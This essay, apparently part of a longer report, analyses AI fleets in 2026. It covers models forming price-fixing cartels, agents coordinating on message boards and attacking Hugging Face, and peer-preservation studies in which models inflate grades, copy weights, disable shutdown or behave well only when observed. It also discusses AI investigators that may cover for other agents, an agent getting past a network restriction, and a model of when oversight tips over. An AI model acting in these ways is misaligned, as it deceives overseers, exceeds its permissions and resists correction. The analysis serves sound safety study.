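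Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In the next contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made the most money and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later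 moved towards doing it anyway.

### Whether conflict protects people

The broken truces help customers by bringing prices down. They also fit cartel theory, in which each member gains by cheating the rest. But cartels between AI systems don't always break down. In a simpler pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight Claude agents, agents that could talk privately explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every way to talk, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

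More importantly, the agents in these experiments opposed one another because they competed for the same customers or the same computer. Mutual checks require agents to oppose others when they harm people. An agent that disables a rival for being in its way might also disable a monitor for the same reason. The fight over the program also damaged what all three agents were supposed to improve.

The truces are more encouraging. In many of them, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to resolve the conflicting orders, as a developer would want. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and no person decided which version to keep. The agent using Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the work their users had asked for.

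Conflict between agents is therefore evidence that AI systems won't automatically unite against people, but it is much weaker evidence that they will protect people from other AI systems.

### Whether groups become more ambitious

A group with modest aims can do only limited harm on purpose. Adapting an argument by Hu and Mallen, Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

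Formation concerns which agents join a group. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to achieve it alone, so it has more reason to seek help. The July agents mostly sought each other out because they were stuck, which fits this mechanism, but they were stuck because their tasks were broken, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, because agents will rarely need help with ordinary goals, and most of those that still need it will have ambitious ones.

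### Illustration 10: who asks for help

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents have an ambitious goal and the rest have modest ones. Half of the ambitious agents get stuck and look for partners. The table shows what happens if modest agents get stuck less often because models improve.

| Modest agents that get stuck | Modest agents seeking partners | Ambitious agents seeking partners | Ambitious share |
|---|---|---|---|
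| 5% | 495 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The group becomes far more ambitious on average, as Anderson predicts, but it shrinks from 545 members to 60, and the number of ambitious agents does not increase. It becomes more dangerous only if the modest majority had been restraining the ambitious agents, or if the remaining agents are capable enough to make up for the group's smaller size. If no agents had ambitious goals at the start, forming the group would not give them any.

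Drift is a change in a group's goals. If members sometimes acquire new goals, ambitious goals might spread furthest because they give an agent more reason to recruit others. Anderson considers this more speculative, and the existing evidence doesn't support it well. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the idea of AI supremacy spread less widely than harmless ideas. A goal also has to appeal to the agents that hear about it. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and a plan to seize power would not obviously have helped them.

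If developers shut down the groups they notice, selection will tend to leave groups that are better hidden and more persistent. Anderson infers that these groups will also be more ambitious. His example is the message board that agents set up again after OpenAI had wiped the first. But the agent that started the new board was stuck on an impossible task, so the same conditions may simply have produced the same behaviour again. Groups could also persist without becoming more ambitious, for example if a habit of looking for test answers survived many clean-ups.

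Records of such incidents could also end up in the training data of later models and make those models more likely to form groups. Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but thinks repeated ones could reinforce the tendency.

As he acknowledges, the July group kept its modest aim throughout. Its members became willing to do more harm for that aim, going from sharing ideas to breaking into another company. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July, when the period Wijk and colleagues examined had ended. A group can therefore become more dangerous without changing its goal, if each new method it discovers gives it access to something more valuable.

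## Whether a fleet can still be corrected once it has gone wrong

Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, but the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems for days. To correct a fleet, someone has to notice the fault and someone has to act on it. Companies increasingly give both jobs to other AI systems, which may protect a faulty system instead of reporting it. Even if the reports are honest, people may respond too late or fix the wrong thing.

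### When one model decides whether another survives

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested whether a model would carry out a routine task if this led to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, the model has to grade a year of financial results from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the honest grade is C, but the company will shut down the other model if it gets that grade. In another, the model has to clear files from a server, including the other model's weights.

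The model sees a company file or a stored memory that records how well it has worked with another model and gives that model a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asks it to protect the other model.

Potter and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All eight protected another model at least some of the time, which the researchers call peer-preservation. Some inflated the other model's marks, copied its weights to another server or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Some also behaved correctly only when they thought people were watching. The models did more for partners they trusted, but they protected uncooperative ones too.

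*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some of the rates, which appear below next to results for models that faced their own shutdown.

| What the model faced | Model | How often it interfered |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a trusted partner | Gemini 3 Flash | 99.7% |
| Deletion of another model's weights | Gemini 3 Pro | up to 97% |
| Its own shutdown, with another model present | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% on average |
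| Its own shutdown, with no other model present | Gemini 3 Pro | 1% on average |
| Its own shutdown, in an earlier experiment | OpenAI's o3 | 79 of 100 runs |

The third and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the model knew of another model. Gemini 3 Flash explained such behaviour by writing that if it were shut down, its partner would "lose its partner". If this result holds in real use, testing a model alone could badly underestimate how much it would resist shutdown in a fleet.

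The last row comes from *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, an early test of single systems. A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did this varied widely between models, and small changes in the instructions had a large effect. For example, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

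A reader of the earlier test suggested that such models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would check whether they finished the task. This would explain why a model with no wish to survive might still resist its own shutdown. It explains peer-preservation less well, because a model that inflates another model's marks is doing its own task badly.

### Whether the scenarios are too artificial

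A few weeks before, Google DeepMind researchers had raised a strong objection to earlier shutdown experiments. They found that models schemed to save themselves mostly when the instructions stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, which businesses almost never use, the risk fell to almost nothing. Kahn reports that Song replied that her team's instructions contained no such language.

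This answers only part of the objection, since a scenario can suggest a role in other ways. The company in these experiments is called OpenBrain, the same name as the company in *AI 2027*, a widely read story about an AI takeover. A model that recognised the name might have continued the story. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible cause, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to protect other models. Song said they don't know which is right, but the need for monitoring is the same in every case.

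She is right if the behaviour carries over to real work, because copied weights are out of their owner's control whatever the motive for copying them. The team found some evidence that it does, since Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights when running in software that companies use to build agents. But this test made only the software realistic and kept the same story.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. The size of the effect is less certain, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the 99.7% rate. Its results in the replication differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team reran the same experiment on that model, it could not reproduce its published values either, possibly because Google had changed the model.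 The replication's sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports 50 runs per condition in the text and 100 in a table.

Its most useful addition was to replace the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected people and AI systems to a similar extent, which counts against the idea that AI systems side with each other because they are AI systems. A model that protects any colleague, human or AI, is still an unreliable supervisor, but it has no evident reason to join other AI systems against people.

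The July agents' loyalty was also mixed, and they protected the group's project more than its members. They worked hard for the group, but they pressed one another to carry out experiments that would end a volunteer's run.

### What this would mean for correction

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected the other model openly. It refused to do the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. This also obstructs correction, but people can see a refusal and do the job themselves, whereas an inflated grade gives them no sign that they need to step in. For a company with thousands of AI supervisors, hidden protection is therefore more dangerous, even if it is less common.

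The evidence on whether training can remove the behaviour is discouraging. The replication measured OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three successive stages of training. Total misbehaviour across the four kinds hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tracked only the copying would have concluded that training had solved most of the problem. These results come from a single small model, and none of the training stages was designed to remove peer-preservation.

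It is also unclear whether more capable models will do better. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected others less. But when the replication let models reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected others more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead, so misunderstanding was rarely the cause.

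In the off-switch game, a system resists being switched off when it trusts its own judgement more than the person's. Haiku's appeals resemble this, but when models quietly inflate marks, the person doesn't have the information needed to judge at all.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The July attack is evidence about how well people do their part in correcting a fleet. OpenAI had several chances to stop it, because the agents had been showing the same behaviour on a smaller scale for weeks.

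| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| From May | used improvised message boards during training | |
| 26 June | gained administrator access to a shared software store, apparently for the first time | |
| 4 to 6 July | had been using a shared board since June | investigated an outage, then wiped the board |
| 7 to 8 July | set up two new boards within about a day | restarted the experiments |
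| 11 to 13 July | attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| By 19 July | gained administrator access to the system that hosted the main board | |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible |

The outage on 4 July was the sort of small failure that a slow takeoff is supposed to provide. It did little damage, came a week before the serious attack, and led people to the message board. But OpenAI treated the board as a technical problem and deleted its contents, leaving everything that had produced it in place. The agents could still write to the shared store, many still had impossible tasks, and the research model still tended to look for collaborators.

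Wijk and colleagues found that the first new board appeared about five hours before the one that became important, in a different part of the store. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services. Blocking any one of these channels would probably have delayed the agents without stopping them, because they were good at finding others. Repairing or removing the broken tasks would have taken away most agents' reason to look for channels.

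Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July, so the agents had another week before anyone connected them with the attack, and they used it to get further into OpenAI's systems.

People took too long to realize that there was something to stop. The agents did not have to resist shutdown for this failure to happen. When people or other programs ended the agents' runs, the runs stopped, and the July records contain little about avoiding shutdown.

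### Why a fleet is hard to investigate

A transcript of a million tokens is about 750,000 words long and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length, and many of the investigated transcripts were several times longer.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They used about $400,000 of computing credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read the transcripts. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large part of the data for a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed both errors only later.

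Subtler distortions worried them more. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the agent's submission was deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the case, wrote that the summary might have overstated its seriousness, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Both AIs had adopted the attackers' view of who could give permission.

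GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was covering for other agents. They found no case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed one. The peer-preservation experiments, which tested an earlier OpenAI model among others, make this worry a little more concrete. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reader, but OpenAI would have had to give its confidential records to a competitor's system.

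The agents under investigation could also alter some of the evidence. Some had tampered with their own records, and resets of their virtual computers had erased short stretches of many transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had the access needed to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded. They think important changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

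The investigation also had limits unrelated to scale. OpenAI set the period it covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The investigators also could not rerun the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. This precaution was sensible, but it meant nobody outside the company could test an explanation by changing one condition and watching what the model did.

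Investigating a single system would raise some of these problems too. A fleet adds a much larger volume of records, the need to trace how agents influenced one another, and a dependence on AI to read the records. This dependence is the most serious problem, because AI investigators that share a fault with the fleet could fail to detect it.

### Pauses in August, September and October

The developers reacted strongly once they understood what had happened. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

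Anthropic also stopped some work after its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, it then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had also shelved the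 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

These costly decisions came quickly after each discovery in 2026, and they show that leading developers can still stop large parts of their work. But the September incident happened less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the safeguards added in August were not enough. Anthropic's partial pause also did not halt its progress. In its October assessment, METR found that the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years.

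### A model of the race between oversight and misbehaviour

Whether corrections of this kind can keep up depends on several quantities that change together. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built a mathematical model of them. It concerns the AI work that goes into building new AI. Cooperative work tends to produce systems that are easier to oversee, while uncooperative work tends to produce systems that resist oversight and pass this trait on. The main variables are:

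- **Uncooperative share:** the part of this work that is uncooperative, set at 5% at the start.
- **Leakage:** how often cooperative systems and people produce uncooperative systems by accident.
- **Self-propagation:** how well uncooperative systems pass on their traits. The central estimate gives them neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.
- **Observability:** the part of all misbehaviour that monitoring finds, set at one half at the start.
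- **Fix rate:** how quickly developers correct the misbehaviour they have found.
- **Evasion:** the ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice, which multiply as systems become more complex and as uncooperative systems work on them.

The model separates finding a problem from fixing it, because only fixes reduce the uncooperative share. In these terms, OpenAI had found the message board by 6 July but had not fixed the problem.

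Cooperative AI systems do much of the monitoring. If the share of uncooperative systems grows, less work goes into monitoring and more into evading it, so developers catch less and the share grows further.

### Illustration 11: where oversight tips over

A simplified version shows how this loop can produce a tipping point. Suppose that AI systems do all the work, both kinds pass on their traits equally well, and hiding misbehaviour is as easy as finding it. Let q be the uncooperative share, k the leakage and f the fraction of uncooperative work that developers catch and turn into cooperative work. The uncooperative share of new work is

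(1 − f)(k(1 − q) + q).

Cooperative systems contribute k(1 − q) by accident, uncooperative systems contribute q by reproducing themselves, and a fraction 1 − f of the total escapes correction. The share stops changing when this expression equals q. If f keeps its starting value f₀, that happens at

q = k(1 − f₀) / (f₀ + k(1 − f₀)).

Now suppose that f shrinks in proportion to the cooperative work that remains, so that f = f₀(1 − q). The share then settles at

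q = k(1 − f₀) / (f₀(1 − k)),

provided that f₀ is greater than k. If it isn't, uncooperative work keeps growing until it has replaced all the rest. The table assumes a leakage of 5%.

| Fraction caught and fixed at first | Long-run uncooperative share if this fraction stays constant | The same if it shrinks with cooperative work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |
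| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 5% | 49% | 100% |

The loop has little effect while developers catch and fix half of the uncooperative work, but it determines the outcome when they fix only as much as leaks in. In this version, the number of uncooperative systems at the start does not affect the end point. A single large clean-up would therefore only delay the end point. Changing it would require a lasting change in leakage or in the fraction fixed.

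### What the full model predicts

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share of uncooperative AIs settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. A fix rate below the central estimate can lead to full takeover in the model. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or raising the fix rate to about six times the estimate would each keep the share below 10%. Faster fixing alone can't bring it much below 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't found.

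People hand over control gradually. On the central path, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to building AI. A quarter of the simulated runs that end above 20% pass that mark within about five months of the same point. These dates assume that AI work keeps doubling at its present pace.

Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. About 35% of all the simulated futures end well. The share is 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI work matches human work, and 29% among those where it is higher. But for every good path there is a bad one that looks almost the same, so the group concludes that a clean record never proves a fleet is safe.

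The numbers deserve little trust. The calculation assumes that all misbehaviour is passed on to later systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. The calculation also keeps leakage constant and assumes that companies and governments never change their policy, although the pauses of August and September were such changes. It is more useful for showing which measurements matter. For example, developers could keep old models and test them again with newer methods to learn how much misbehaviour the original tests missed.

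The July attack suggests that the model also lacks a variable for how fast traits spread between agents. OpenAI's agents didn't have to train a successor to pass on their methods, because new agents learned them from the message board within minutes. Traits passed on this way could spread faster than a process that works at the pace of new model releases could correct them.

### Illustration 12: when a pause is worth its cost

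A pause costs a company more as it hands more of its work to agents. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer 14 units and would prevent an incident that does 1,000 units of damage. If everyone's losses count, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of the incident exceeds 1.4% (14/1,000). If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage and others bear the rest, as Hugging Face did, the developer gains from pausing only when the chance exceeds 14%.

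| | Worth pausing for everybody together if the chance is above | Worth pausing for the developer if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Present dependence | 1.4% | 14% |
| Ten times the cost of stopping | 14% | never |
| Ten times the cost and ten times the damage | 1.4% | 14% |

If stopping the agents causes ten times the losses, a developer that considers only its own losses won't pause even when the incident is certain. If the possible damage also grows tenfold, the thresholds for pausing stay the same. Dependence on the agents therefore makes correction less likely mainly when stopping causes immediate and certain losses, while people underestimate the damage from continuing or leave others to bear it.

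### Whether small failures have taught enough

A slow takeoff was supposed to let people learn from failures they could survive. The events of 2026 partly support this hope. The July attack did serious damage but left people in control, and developers learned things from it that they had not learned from any single-agent test. OpenAI learned that agents it had meant to isolate would find each other, that impossible tasks can drive agents to attack outsiders, and that training agents to collaborate may encourage them to do so without permission. The attack was the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano had feared might never come. Afterward, OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand full transcripts, and it later gave up training time as a precaution.

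However, the warnings in May, June and early July, which did little harm, led to few changes, and OpenAI acted decisively only after its agents had broken into another company. Even then, the September agent got past a network restriction, as the July agents had, by a different route. People seem to learn how to block the last method agents used faster than they learn how to remove the reasons agents look for one.

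Correction is harder when agents act quickly. The agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems within hours, while OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents were involved and over a month to publish a full account. A slow takeoff gives people years to learn, but no extra time to respond during an incident.

Dependence on AI has not yet prevented anyone from stopping. The companies have mainly interrupted training and testing, which delays new products but leaves customers with working systems. Switching off the bookkeeping agents of ten thousand firms would be much harder to justify after an incident as ambiguous as an outage. Even inside AI companies, a complete stop is becoming difficult. Anthropic's agents do a growing part of its research, and automated monitors check nearly everything they do. If a company in that position distrusted all of its models at once, it would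 lose most of its oversight as well as the agents' work.

Society has probably not reached Christiano's point of no recovery, since the July agents depended on computers that people could turn off, and people did regain control. But how far society is from that point depends on having monitors, investigators and substitutes that don't share the fleet's faults, and the July investigation already had to proceed without such an investigator.
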